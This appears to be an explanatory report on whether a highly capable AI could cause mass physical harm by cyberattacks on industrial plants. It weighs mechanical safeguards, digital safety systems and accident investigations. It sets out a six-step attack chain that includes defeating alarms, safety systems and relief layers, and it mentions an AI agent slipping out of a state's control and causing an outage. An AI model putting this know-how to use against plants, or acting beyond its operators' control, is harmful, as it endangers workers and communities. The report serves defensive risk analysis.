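# Could a highly capable AI cause a physical catastrophe through cyberattacks alone? Engineered safety limits in industrial plants

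## The question, and how an industrial plant is controlled and protected

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical machinery. They set the valves in a refinery, keep a power station's turbines at the right speed and control the amount of disinfectant in a town's water. Like other computers, they have flaws that attackers can use, and AI systems have recently become very good at finding and exploiting them. This raises the question of whether a sufficiently capable AI could kill or injure people on a large scale just by breaking into a plant's computers, with nobody on site to help it.

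OpenAI treats the possibility as real. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves the "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. It warns that exploits for all software could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The opposing view is based on how plant equipment works. In Dakota Digital Academy's *A New Approach to OT Cybersecurity*, Andrew Ginter, a vice president at the industrial security vendor Waterfall Security, gives the standard example of a relief valve, which the pressure in a vessel forces open before the vessel can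 burst. The valve has no processor, and Ginter calls it "unhackable". If enough of a plant's safeguards are like that, the valves, the trips (automatic shutdowns by protective devices) and the physics of the process limit what any command can do, however capable the attacker.

Both sides concede a good deal. Ginter accepts that digital safety systems have replaced most of the old mechanical devices over the past decade because they are cheaper and more reliable, and that their software has flaws an attacker might use. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Ivezic (2026), an alarmed practitioner, estimates in *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits* that such a model cuts the hacking part of an industrial attack from years and millions of dollars to hours and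 thousands of dollars, but accepts that the attacker still has to know which commands would make a turbine overspeed or a reactor overheat. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, argues that owners should design plants so that no cyberattack can cause the worst failures, which limits the damage however sophisticated the attack. Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has urged this on industry for more than a decade, which implies that relief valves do not already prevent the worst failures at every plant.

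### What counts as a catastrophe

"Physical catastrophe" here means deaths, injuries or destruction on a large scale. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, puts numbers on that scale. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation.

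SB 53 covers only some kinds of incident, including a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This report applies the law's thresholds to any AI-enabled attack, whether or not a person directs the model, but counts only physical destruction as damage. The law also counts damage to intangible property, so the loss of a bank's records could pass the $1 billion threshold without any physical damage.

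The narrowing matters because much of what officials fear is interruption rather than destruction. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), seven former senior officials and security experts described their worries about a major AI-enabled attack, and several pointed to water and electricity. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worried about attackers turning off the lights and perhaps disabling the backup systems too. Stuart Madnick, a cybersecurity researcher at MIT, told NBC Los Angeles in 2024 that a power plant hackers merely stop is running again fairly quickly, while one that explodes or burns down is out for weeks or months because many of its parts are custom-made. A blackout still counts as a physical catastrophe if it kills or injures enough people.

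Harm to a whole country is on a different scale. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, estimates that a $100 billion attack on the US grid would have to leave some 100 million people without power for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption of the worst cyberattack on a grid so far. Figures in Wyman (2017), *Consider the Consequences*, are consistent with that ratio. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to close to 225,000 people for up to six hours, which is at most 1.35 million person-hours, compared with 16.8 billion in the US scenario. Extinction, the death of all or nearly all people, is a far greater harm still, and whether a refinery can explode has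 little bearing on it.

### What "cyberattack alone" leaves out

An attack counts as a cyberattack alone if the attacker takes every step through computers and networks, with no accomplice, robot or weapon on site. This excludes bribing an engineer to close a valve, because the engineer is an accomplice, but includes falsifying the readings on a screen so that an operator makes the wrong move, because the operator is a victim. The definition is strict because AI might also help people build bombs or recruit saboteurs, and those attacks would depend heavily on something other than hacking skill.

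The definition covers both deliberate and accidental harm. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, told Axios that a state already inside the systems behind food and water supplies might lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage.

### Office computers, plant computers and stored energy

An industrial company usually has two kinds of network. Its information technology (IT) handles email, payroll and orders. Its operational technology (OT) runs the equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

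Ginter distinguishes IT from OT by their worst outcomes. In IT, the worst outcome is often the theft of thousands of employees' personal details, after which the company pays several million dollars a year for identity-theft insurance. In OT, a steam turbine in a large power plant can shake itself to pieces, and replacing it takes nine to twelve months and costs several hundred million dollars. Metro trains can also collide at rush hour, with hundreds of casualties. Under SB 53's thresholds, the loss of the turbine alone would not count as a catastrophe, but the metro collision probably would.

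The danger in these accidents comes from what the plant already holds, such as hot liquid under pressure, a heavy rotor at full speed or a tank of toxic gas. The signal that opens a valve is typically a current of 4 to 20 thousandths of an ampere, far too little to damage a steel vessel. Without these hazards, the same break-in would do much less harm. For example, many water utilities are replacing chlorine gas, which is toxic, with less hazardous disinfectants. Wyman, a control systems engineer at Idaho National Laboratory, points out that this also removes the risk that someone could maliciously make the process release the gas, "if that were even possible".

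### One vessel and its safeguards

Consider a steel vessel in which a burner heats a flammable liquid under pressure. This is a textbook case, since guidance from the international standards body IEC (2003) on safety systems for the process industries includes a fault tree for overpressure in a pressurised vessel.

A sensor on the vessel turns the pressure into a small electric current. The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, which converts it into a number and compares it with the pressure the operators want, known as the set point. If the pressure is too high, the PLC sends a current to the fuel valve, which closes a little, and the burner cools. The cycle repeats all day without human help. Operators in a control room can see the pressure and change the set point on a screen. The controllers and screens make up the basic control system. In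 most plants, the PLC keeps regulating the vessel if the screens fail, but operators cannot control the vessel from a screen if the PLC fails.

Every command that has a physical effect reaches the equipment through a controller's output. Wyman notes that an observer on the equipment's side of that output could not tell whether the signal came from a refinery's whole network, a lawn-sprinkler controller or a person at a switch. A forged command therefore works as well as a genuine one. An intruder on the network can learn something about the process from the screens and the controllers' programs, but cannot see how the engineers wired the physical circuit. For example, the intruder would not see a pressure switch that cuts off the burner with no computer involved.

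Suppose the pressure climbs and the PLC does not bring it down, perhaps because a valve has stuck or an intruder has changed the set point. An alarm sounds, and the operator can shut off the fuel. If the operator does nothing, the safety instrumented system (SIS) should trip the burner once the pressure passes a fixed limit. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the basic control system. If it fails too, the pressure opens the relief valve and the contents escape to a flare, where they burn. A dike around the vessel can hold a spill, and after that there are firefighters and evacuation plans.

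Safety engineers call these safeguards protection layers. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC/ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the standard diagram, which starts with the design of the process and extends outwards to the surrounding community's emergency response. Because of these layers, ordinary mistakes seldom end in disaster. Wyman recalls an operator who doubted that an attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done by mistake.

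The operator had a point, but an attacker, unlike a mistake, can also disable the alarm. The basic control system, the alarms and the SIS are hackable safeguards, meaning that they depend on computers and an attacker can disable or mislead them through a network. Wyman warns that a single attack could defeat all three, since companies often connect the SIS to the same network as the basic controls. Such an attack cannot reach the relief valve or the dike. According to Wyman, usually only hazardous operations such as refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants install an SIS. Elsewhere, the main protection against equipment damage typically runs in the same controller that operates the equipment, and is sometimes the only protection.

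### The chain an attack must complete

High-impact attacks on plants take planning and persistence. Wyman, following earlier work by Assante and Lee, divides them into two stages. The intruders first break in much as they would at any company, and collect information about the networks and the process. Then they develop, test and deliver an attack that will have a physical effect. That effect can set off a chain of others. In Wyman's worked example, malicious commands to a waterworks pump could overheat the motor or send pressure surges down the pipe, and a broken pipe could flood nearby homes and let contaminants into the drinking water. At each step, engineers check whether something physical, such as a circuit breaker or a surge tank, would stop the sequence. The early steps happen one after another and are easier to stop. Later the damage branches, and stopping it becomes expensive or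 impossible.

For mass harm, the chain has six links:

1. Reach the control network. Attackers commonly come in through the office network. Some plants guard the crossing with a unidirectional gateway, hardware that can physically send data out of the plant but not in.
2. Command the equipment. This can be easy for an intruder who has got that far, because most control systems do not check who sent a command.
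3. Drive the process somewhere dangerous. The attacker must know what would overpressure this vessel, with this liquid in it. Ivezic thinks that knowledge is much more common than hacking skill, since tens of thousands of engineers have it. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*, a piece from an organisation that teaches AI safety, treats the study of a target as one of the two costliest stages of an attack, and as work that AI could automate.
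4. Get past every protection layer. At the vessel that means the alarm and its operator, the SIS and the relief valve.
5. Release enough energy or material to hurt people. A vessel that bursts in an empty yard is an expensive accident. The same vessel beside an occupied building could be a catastrophe.
6. For the largest harms, repeat all this at many sites. The GovAI researchers found no single narrow technical bottleneck in a $100 billion grid attack. What appeared to hold attackers back was the capacity to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

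An attack that fails at any of the first five links may still cost the owner a lot of money, but it does not cause a physical catastrophe at that site. Better hacking directly helps an attacker get in, issue commands and get past safeguards that run on computers, but it cannot change how much chlorine a tank holds or how close the plant is to a town.

The rest of this report follows the chain, though not in strict order. It starts with the protection layers, first mechanical and then computerised, because the dispute is mostly about them. Past attacks and tests of AI models then show how far intruders have got in reaching control networks, commanding equipment and pushing a process outside its safe limits. The report then turns to industrial accidents, which indicate how much one site can release, and to the problem of striking many sites. All of this is needed to judge the final question,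 which is whether greater intelligence would get an attacker past a link that has held so far.

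## Mechanical safeguards and what they can and cannot stop

A spring-loaded relief valve is a metal disc held over an opening in a vessel by a spring. The valve opens when the contents of the vessel push on the disc harder than the spring does.

The upward force is the pressure multiplied by the area of the opening, which engineers call the seat. Suppose the valve should open at 10 bar, about ten times the pressure of the atmosphere, and the seat measures 10 square centimetres. In standard units that is 1,000,000 newtons per square metre acting on 0.001 square metres:

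F = P × A = 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 newtons

The spring therefore has to hold about the weight of a 100-kilogram person. The contents push on the disc with 900 newtons at 9 bar, which leaves it on its seat, and with 1,100 newtons at 11 bar, which lifts it. An intruder who makes the control room's screen show 6 bar doesn't change either force. Changing the opening pressure requires someone on site to turn a screw on the valve itself, so a cyberattack alone can't do it.

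The valve also has to open wide enough for material to escape faster than the process feeds it in or generates it, or the pressure in the vessel won't fall. A valve with the right spring but too small an opening will lift at 10 bar, and the pressure will keep rising. Most problems with relief valves come from this second requirement.

*Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes two other pressure-relief devices that, like the relief valve, work without a computer. A rupture disc is a thin sheet, usually metal, that tears along etched lines at a chosen pressure. It costs much less than a relief valve but cannot close again, so engineers use it where they rarely expect to need it. A buckling pin holds a valve in position until the force on the valve bends the pin. It acts faster than a relief valve or rupture disc, so it is suitable for venting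 certain fast-burning explosions, and a worker can replace the pin without opening up the process.

### The overspeed trip

Turbines and other fast rotating machines can spin too fast. If the load disappears while steam keeps flowing, the shaft speeds up until something breaks. *Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, an article from Marszal and McGlone's engineering consultancy, Kenexis, explains the traditional remedy. A spring holds a small weight in the shaft. As the shaft turns faster, the weight pulls outwards. At a certain speed it moves far enough to strike a switch arm, and a mechanical linkage shuts the steam valve.

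The outward pull depends on the mass m of the weight, its distance r from the centre of the shaft and the speed of rotation ω, in radians per second:

F = mω²r

A 0.1-kilogram weight 5 centimetres from the centre pulls outward with a force of about 490 newtons at 3,000 revolutions per minute (ω ≈ 314 radians per second), a common speed for large generators on 50-hertz grids. At 3,300 revolutions per minute (ω ≈ 346 radians per second), the force is about 600 newtons. Because the force grows with the square of the speed, a 10 percent rise in speed increases it by 21 percent. A spring that holds the weight against up to 600 newtons therefore has a comfortable margin at normal speed and lets the weight move outward at about 10 percent overspeed.

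Once the weight starts to move, r grows, and the pull grows with it, by about 12 newtons per millimetre in this example. If the spring's force rises by less than that per millimetre, the weight flies all the way out instead of hovering at the edge, so the trip is quick and complete.

Like the relief valve, the trip takes no commands. It still depends on the steam valve closing when the linkage pulls it, and it responds only to speed. For turbines, Ginter's *Cybersecurity Approaches Unique to OT Security* adds the torque-limiting clutch, which also has no processor and limits the twisting force that can pass through a shaft.

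### Limits in the process itself

Some safety limits need no protective device because the equipment physically cannot exceed them, whatever command it receives. A pump can raise the pressure in a closed pipe only to a certain point before it stops moving liquid. *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, a set of slides by Marszal, proposes installing pipes that can withstand more pressure than the pump can develop. If the pump can reach 12 bar and the pipe can withstand 20 bar, running the pump at full power against a closed valve will not burst the pipe.

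That reasoning covers only steady pressure. When a moving column of liquid stops suddenly, its momentum creates a pressure wave, known as hydraulic hammer, whose pressure can briefly far exceed the pump's. Ginter, writing for Dakota Digital Academy, calls this the worst case for a petrochemical pipeline because the wave travels at the speed of sound in the liquid and can rupture the line. The pipe therefore needs a margin for surges or a device that absorbs them.

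Heaters have a maximum output, and a vessel cannot release more than it holds. In waterworks, the size of a dosing pump can cap the amount of chemical that enters the supply. In *AI Guardrails #3*, Bochman recommends that utilities that let AI systems adjust the dosing use equipment that cannot exceed a maximum feed rate, whatever the software recommends. For every function an AI system might influence, Bochman asks which physical control would prevent a catastrophe if the AI were wrong. A cap set by pump size works equally well against a bad recommendation and a malicious command.

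Limits of this kind have no moving parts that can stick, but they hold only while the design stays the same. A company that installs a bigger pump or makes bigger batches raises the limit, perhaps without noticing.

### The case for "unhackable"

Marszal and McGlone base their argument on ordinary equipment failure. Valves stick and sensors break even when nobody attacks them, so process engineers have spent decades fitting plants with devices that respond to a dangerous condition whatever its cause. Many of these devices predate computers. A relief valve that protects a vessel when a control valve jams shut also protects it when an intruder shuts that control valve.

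According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016), a professional body that also published Marszal and McGlone's book, an accident counts as hackable only if an attacker could both cause it and defeat every safeguard against it. One relief valve is therefore enough to keep an accident from counting as hackable. The Security PHA Review, the plant study that Kenexis sells, applies this test to each accident. Marszal and McGlone write that in a plant that passes, a trained attacker at an operator's station with full access might shut the process down but could do no physical damage.

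The two authors are, respectively, the president and the chief marketing officer of Kenexis. Ginter works for Waterfall Security, which sells unidirectional gateways, and lists these gateways alongside relief valves and clutches as tools that the security standards neglect. These affiliations don't affect the physics, which anyone can check with the two formulas above, but they are a reason to be more careful with what all three say about how well protected plants already are and how easily owners can close the gaps.

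Marszal and McGlone observed in 2019 that cyberattacks on industrial controls had done very little physical damage, and they credited the way engineers safeguard plants. The record fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if few attackers had seriously tried. They also mention a few cases in which operators noticed odd behaviour and prevented damage, though they consider operators a hackable safeguard.

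Another argument is that simple devices would have stopped the best-known incidents. Kenexis believes a relief valve could have prevented the damage at a pumping station on the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline in 2008, which some reports attributed to hackers. It also thinks it reasonable to assume that overspeed and overpressure devices could have prevented most of the damage from Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium centrifuges. This may be right, but both examples assume that the device was missing, so they are better evidence for installing such devices than for the safety of existing plants.

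The book's claims are more limited than the word "unhackable" suggests. Its worked examples range from designs that are already safe against cyberattack to designs where an attack could be devastating. They support the argument that owners can make a plant safe in this way, and that many plants are already protected against many accidents.

### T2 Laboratories

The test is whether an attacker can disable the safeguard, assuming the safeguard is adequate. An explosion in Jacksonville, Florida, shows how important that assumption is.

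T2 Laboratories was a small company that made a petrol additive in a steel reactor of about 9,300 litres. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes the process and was published by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Operators loaded the reactor with sodium metal and two organic liquids, then heated it until the sodium melted and began to react. The reaction itself gave off heat. The operator turned the heating off at about 149°C and started the cooling at about 182°C. The cooling worked by letting water boil in a jacket around the reactor.

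On 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the cooling failed. Investigators could not determine which part had failed, but the system had no backup, so a stuck valve or a blocked pipe could have stopped it. Above about 199°C, 17 degrees higher than the point where cooling should have begun, a second, much more violent reaction started between the sodium and the solvent. Ten minutes after the operator first reported trouble, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 640 kilograms of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, most of them workers at neighbouring businesses. This toll is below this report's threshold for a catastrophe.

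The reactor's rupture disc did burst, but too late to relieve the pressure, according to the Safety Board. Employees told investigators that one of the owners, a chemical engineer, had sized the disc for the most hydrogen the process should produce in normal operation. Nobody appears to have considered what would happen in a runaway reaction.

The Safety Board concluded that a relief device of any size, if set at 28 bar like T2's disc, would probably have failed once the second reaction had begun. It had a laboratory run T2's recipe in small sealed cells, where the second reaction raised the pressure by about 2,200 bar per minute. At that rate the pressure would climb from 28 bar to 83 bar, the reactor's original design pressure, in about a second and a half. The same disc set at about 5 bar would probably have worked. It would have opened during the first reaction, and the boiling liquids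 would have carried off heat and unreacted material before the mixture became hot enough for the second.

The heater at T2 is a good example of a process limit that held. Investigators ruled out the explanation that someone had left the heating on, because the cooling system could remove more than ten times as much heat as the heater could supply. A command to heat at full power would therefore have achieved little while the cooling worked, but without cooling the heater's limit made no difference, since the chemicals supplied the heat. The quantity of material was also a limit, and T2 had raised it by a third in 2005, with no record of any further safety analysis.

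T2's operators ran the cooling from a computerised control system. A false command can stop cooling water just as a stuck valve can, so an attacker would not have had to tamper with the rupture disc. No hacker was involved in the explosion, however, and the investigators found no evidence of a fault in the control system.

However, an attacker would have had to work out from the chemistry that the second reaction existed, or trigger it by luck. The owners were probably unaware of it even after 174 batches, and the investigators found nothing published about the reactive hazards of making this additive. Stolen plant documents would not have revealed it.

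### A relief valve that opened on time

T2 may have been an unusual case, because the company handled an exotic chemical and never carried out the hazard study that one of its own consultants had recommended. A more recent explosion involved sugar. On 12 November 2024 a reactor burst at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring for food, killing two employees and seriously injuring three others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

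The reactor had a vent valve that let out steam and gas during normal operation. Eighteen minutes before the explosion, the valve was shut, although the programmable logic controller was commanding it to open fully. The investigators never found out why. The escaping steam had helped cool the reactor, so the temperature climbed. The sugar began to decompose faster, which released more heat and carbon dioxide, and the cooling water could not remove the heat fast enough.

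The reactor had a rupture disc and a relief valve in series on a separate pipe, both set to open at 5.2 bar. They opened about three minutes before the reactor failed. The pressure dipped, then rose to 16.3 bar at the last reading, more than three times the reactor's rated pressure. Both devices worked as designed, but the arrangement would have needed four times the capacity to save the reactor.

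Modelling for the investigation found that the rupture disc would have prevented the rupture if the factory had not installed a relief valve behind it. The disc's opening measured 81 square centimetres and the valve's only 27, so the valve restricted the flow.

Kentucky requires pressure vessels to follow a code that obliges the owner to determine "all potential overpressure scenarios" and how to protect against each. The factory's staff said they had based the new reactor's relief system on that of an older one, for which they had no design documents. Tests in 2012 had shown that the ingredients of another of the company's products could react in this way, and the company had enlarged the relief systems on two other reactors, but the team that designed the new reactor did not know this.

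Such accidents also happen at major companies. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosions, Fires, and Toxic Ethylene Oxide Release at Dow Louisiana Operations* lists relief design among the safety issues in a July 2023 accident at a plant of one of the world's largest chemical companies. In a 2002 study, the Board counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States over about two decades. Runaway reactions accounted for 35 percent of them.

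Engineers design a relief system for the events they have considered, but an intruder may cause others. Designers commonly assume one failure at a time because two unrelated failures are unlikely to coincide, but someone who controls the plant's computers can cause both at once. Idaho National Laboratory has concluded that traditional hazard analysis, developed for physical and operational risks, often doesn't adequately address cyber threats.

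This objection is weaker for vessels that only receive gas from a pipeline. The worst inflow depends on the supply pressure and the pipe's width, so an engineer can size the valve for that inflow without listing every way it might happen. Valves for chemical reactors are harder to size, because the mixture can generate gas and heat at a rate that nobody has measured.

### What a relief valve leaves uncovered

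Even a generously sized relief valve protects only against too much pressure. It will not stop a tank from overflowing, an overdose of disinfectant from entering the water supply or two metro trains from colliding. Its protection also depends on the vessel keeping its strength. Steel weakens when it gets very hot, so a vessel in a fire can burst before it reaches the pressure at which its valve opens.

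At a refinery, whatever comes out of the relief valve usually goes to a flare. At Louisville it went through a long pipe to a catch tank of about 17,000 litres, which vented through a scrubber, a device that washes gas before releasing it. Friction in the pipe slows the flow, so the larger relief valve that the investigators specified would have needed a pipe 10 inches wide instead of the existing 6.

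If a vessel's contents are toxic, the equipment that treats what the relief valve releases matters as much as the valve. Scrubbers generally need pumps, and flares need a pilot flame, and plants often control both by computer. An attacker who cannot hack the valve may therefore still be able to switch off the treatment equipment. The valve would then keep the vessel from bursting by releasing untreated toxic material, and people downwind might not be any safer.

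Mechanical devices also wear out. In the article for Dakota Digital Academy, Ginter writes that experts working beside a refinery's catalytic cracker would want four relief valves, because of metal fatigue and corrosion, and the longer password as well. A worn valve often looks sound until somebody tests it. After the Louisville explosion, the Safety Board tested the relief valve from the neighbouring reactor, which was the same model with the same setting, by raising the pressure until it opened. It opened at 5.3 bar, within tolerance of its 5.2 bar setting. If owners skip such tests, a valve that no hacker can disable may rust shut without their noticing.

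### Why owners replace mechanical devices

Owners have been replacing these mechanical devices with digital safety systems, partly because the devices wear, and Ginter accepts this trend. Critics of the mechanical approach object that going back would mean paying more for equipment that fails more often.

The critics have a strong point, because a more reliable trip is not necessarily harder to hack. Digital trips fail at random less often than mechanical ones, which can rust, for example, but someone might disable a digital trip deliberately, perhaps when it matters most. No command can make a mechanical trip fail. An owner who replaces mechanical trips with digital ones therefore probably reduces the number of accidents but adds a way to cause one on purpose. Since accidents happen every year and destructive cyberattacks hardly ever do, the switch can be reasonable for each owner and still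 leave industry as a whole more exposed to a very capable attacker.

Sources seem to conflict on how far digital systems have replaced mechanical safeguards. Ginter writes that most of the old mechanisms have gone, and gives relief valves and overspeed governors as examples. Marszal and McGlone call relief valves ubiquitous and note that US state law requires them on virtually all pressure vessels. The most likely explanation is that the extent of replacement differs by device. Relief valves remain on pressure vessels because the law requires them, even where the rest of the protection is digital. Neither account mentions a comparable law for overspeed trips, and the change there is easier to see. In about 2015, Kenexis described mechanical trips as very common, especially on older machines, and said designers had only recently turned to programmable ones.

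Neither Ginter nor Kenexis gives a figure for how many plants or machines still have mechanical protection. "Most" and "ubiquitous" are the judgements of experienced practitioners and should not be turned into percentages. The only sure way to find out whether a given plant has this protection is to inspect its equipment.

### Cyber-Informed Engineering

Ginter's reply to the critics draws on Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE), a programme that the US Department of Energy funds and Idaho National Laboratory runs. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents CIE's twelve principles as a complement to existing cybersecurity standards. The laboratory describes the approach as extra protection, built into the design, for when the cyber defences fail.

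Engineers first identify the most harmful way the process could be misused. If the result would be unacceptable and a credible cyberattack could cause it, they look for a measure that would prevent it with high confidence. The older mechanical devices are one option. Where they are too expensive or unreliable, Ginter argues, engineers should change the design in some other way, for instance by giving a rooftop solar inverter a second processor that handles safety and that no network can reach.

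The programme's engineers at Idaho National Laboratory would rather eliminate a hazard, substitute something less dangerous or build in an engineered control than rely on written procedures, which they consider cheap but less effective. The waterworks that give up chlorine gas are making such a substitution.

Some of the measures are simple. Two of the laboratory's staff, Wright and St. Michel, told Industrial Cyber in *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* that some solutions add analog or manual controls that can physically interrupt a process disrupted by digital sabotage. Marszal and McGlone describe one such control, which they call an analog mimic of the digital function. An engineer can split the current that carries a sensor's reading and run one branch to a relay that has no processor. When the current passes a fixed limit, the relay cuts power to a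 valve, which then moves to its safe position whatever the safety computer is doing.

The mimic is probably the best answer to the complaint about cost, since the owner keeps the digital system and adds only a few components. But it needs a trustworthy sensor, so Marszal specifies an analog transmitter. The relay also reacts only to a single measurement crossing a threshold, so it cannot easily copy a safety function that relies on calculation. Marszal and McGlone write that designers will always have this option, but *A Q&A with the Author*, ISA's interview about the book, is more cautious and says that a plant has to rely on cybersecurity where an inherently secure safeguard is not feasible.

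Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a 2025 report that introduces a database of engineered controls, defines them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels". The category therefore includes logic as well as springs and relays. Such logic may be very hard to defeat, particularly on an isolated processor, but the simple argument from forces and areas doesn't apply to it, and someone has to check how well the isolation works.

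CIE has the advantage of starting from the outcome, so engineers can ask what would happen if the reactor burst without having to guess whether a hacker or a blocked pipe would be the cause. At T2, this would have given them a reason to test the chemicals, but they would still have needed the test results to learn that a disc set at 28 bar was useless and that one set at 5 bar could have helped.

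The programme can help only plants whose owners apply it. The laboratory's published method, *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, covers existing systems as well as new ones. Formal standards have been slower to change. Ginter complains that almost none of the cybersecurity standards and regulations of the past two decades mention tools such as relief valves. In *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a May 2026 presentation hosted by the standards institute NIST, Lampe was still discussing how to define engineering controls and close a gap in NIST's catalogue of security measures.

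## Computerised safety systems and the arithmetic of independent layers

Relief valves and overspeed trips each guard against one physical danger. For many others, such as a tank that overfills or a reactor that overheats, a hazardous plant depends on its safety instrumented system (SIS), which runs on computers and so can be hacked. Engineers decide whether a plant is safe enough by estimating how often each safeguard, including the SIS, fails and multiplying the estimates. This makes sense only if the safeguards fail independently.

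### How an SIS works

An SIS performs several separate tasks, called safety instrumented functions. Each function uses one or more sensors, a safety computer and one or more valves or motors. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes a function that stops a chemical reactor from overflowing. A sensor measures the liquid level, and if it gets too high, the safety computer closes a valve on the pipe that feeds the reactor. The basic control system also regulates the level, but with its own sensor, computer and valve, so the shutdown still works if any of those breaks. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, strongly recommends this separation, which extends to power supplies.

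Engineers also choose valves that move to a safe position when they lose power. For a fuel or feed valve, that position is usually closed. The safety computer keeps the valve open by sending current to a small electric valve, which holds compressed air in the main valve's actuator against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. A cut cable, a power failure or a failed computer therefore has the same effect as a deliberate trip. Crude attacks on an SIS are fairly harmless because an intruder who crashes the safety computer shuts the plant down. To make an accident possible, the intruder has to keep the current flowing while the process becomes dangerous.

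Sensors can fail in two directions. A sensor that sticks at a normal reading misses a real danger, while one that reads too high shuts the plant down for nothing. Many functions therefore use three sensors and trip when any two of them agree, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting. Suppose each sensor has a chance p of missing a real danger. The vote fails if exactly two sensors miss it or if all three do:

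P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 100, P is about 3 in 10,000. The same formula applies to false trips, so voting makes both kinds of error rarer. Two sensors can make one kind rarer only by making the other more common. If either sensor can trip the plant, false trips are about twice as frequent as with a single sensor, and if both have to agree, the function misses about twice as many real dangers.

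The formula holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a technician miscalibrates all three in the same way, or an intruder falsifies all three readings, the vote will be wrong even though the readings agree.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when needed.

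| Level | PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The PFD covers the whole function, from sensor to valve. According to Tantawy and colleagues, sensors and valves are often the weakest parts, so engineers who need a lower PFD usually change those and leave the computer mostly unchanged. Adding a second sensor doesn't fix a flaw in the computer's software.

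Take a function that suffers 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 57 years. Safety functions are idle most of the time, so a failure may go unnoticed until someone tests the function or the plant needs it. Just after a test, the chance that the function has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily to about λT, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The average over that time is half as much. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours:

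PFD ≈ λT/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.009

This is just inside SIL 2. If the owner tests the function only every two years, the PFD doubles to about 0.018, which is SIL 1.

Three sets of this equipment, voting two out of three, would have a PFD of about (λT)², or 0.0003, if they failed independently. But if 5 percent of the dangerous failures affect all three sets at once, those failures add 0.05 × 0.009, or about 0.0004, to the PFD. That is more than the independent failures contribute, even when nobody attacks the plant.

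The failure rate covers faults such as stuck valves and burnt-out circuits, but not the possibility of someone changing the safety computer's program. In *CyberPHA*, a presentation for the safety consultancy aeSolutions, Morella (2019) warns that a SIL rating does not make an SIS immune to cyberattack, and cites the Triton malware, which attackers planted in an SIS.

### Multiplying the layers

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, set out the method that companies commonly use to decide whether they need an SIS and how good it must be. In a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers take one accident scenario at a time. They estimate how often the event that starts it happens and multiply by the PFD of each independent safeguard:

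accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ …

Suppose the control system on the heated vessel from the start of this report fails and drives the pressure up once in ten years. Operators fail to respond properly to the alarm one time in ten. The SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents per year

That is one accident in a million years for this scenario at one vessel. Ten thousand similar vessels would together have about one such accident a century. Tantawy and colleagues use the same figure as the target for an overflow that could kill two or more people. If the estimated frequency is above the target, the engineers add a safeguard, improve an existing one or make the starting event rarer.

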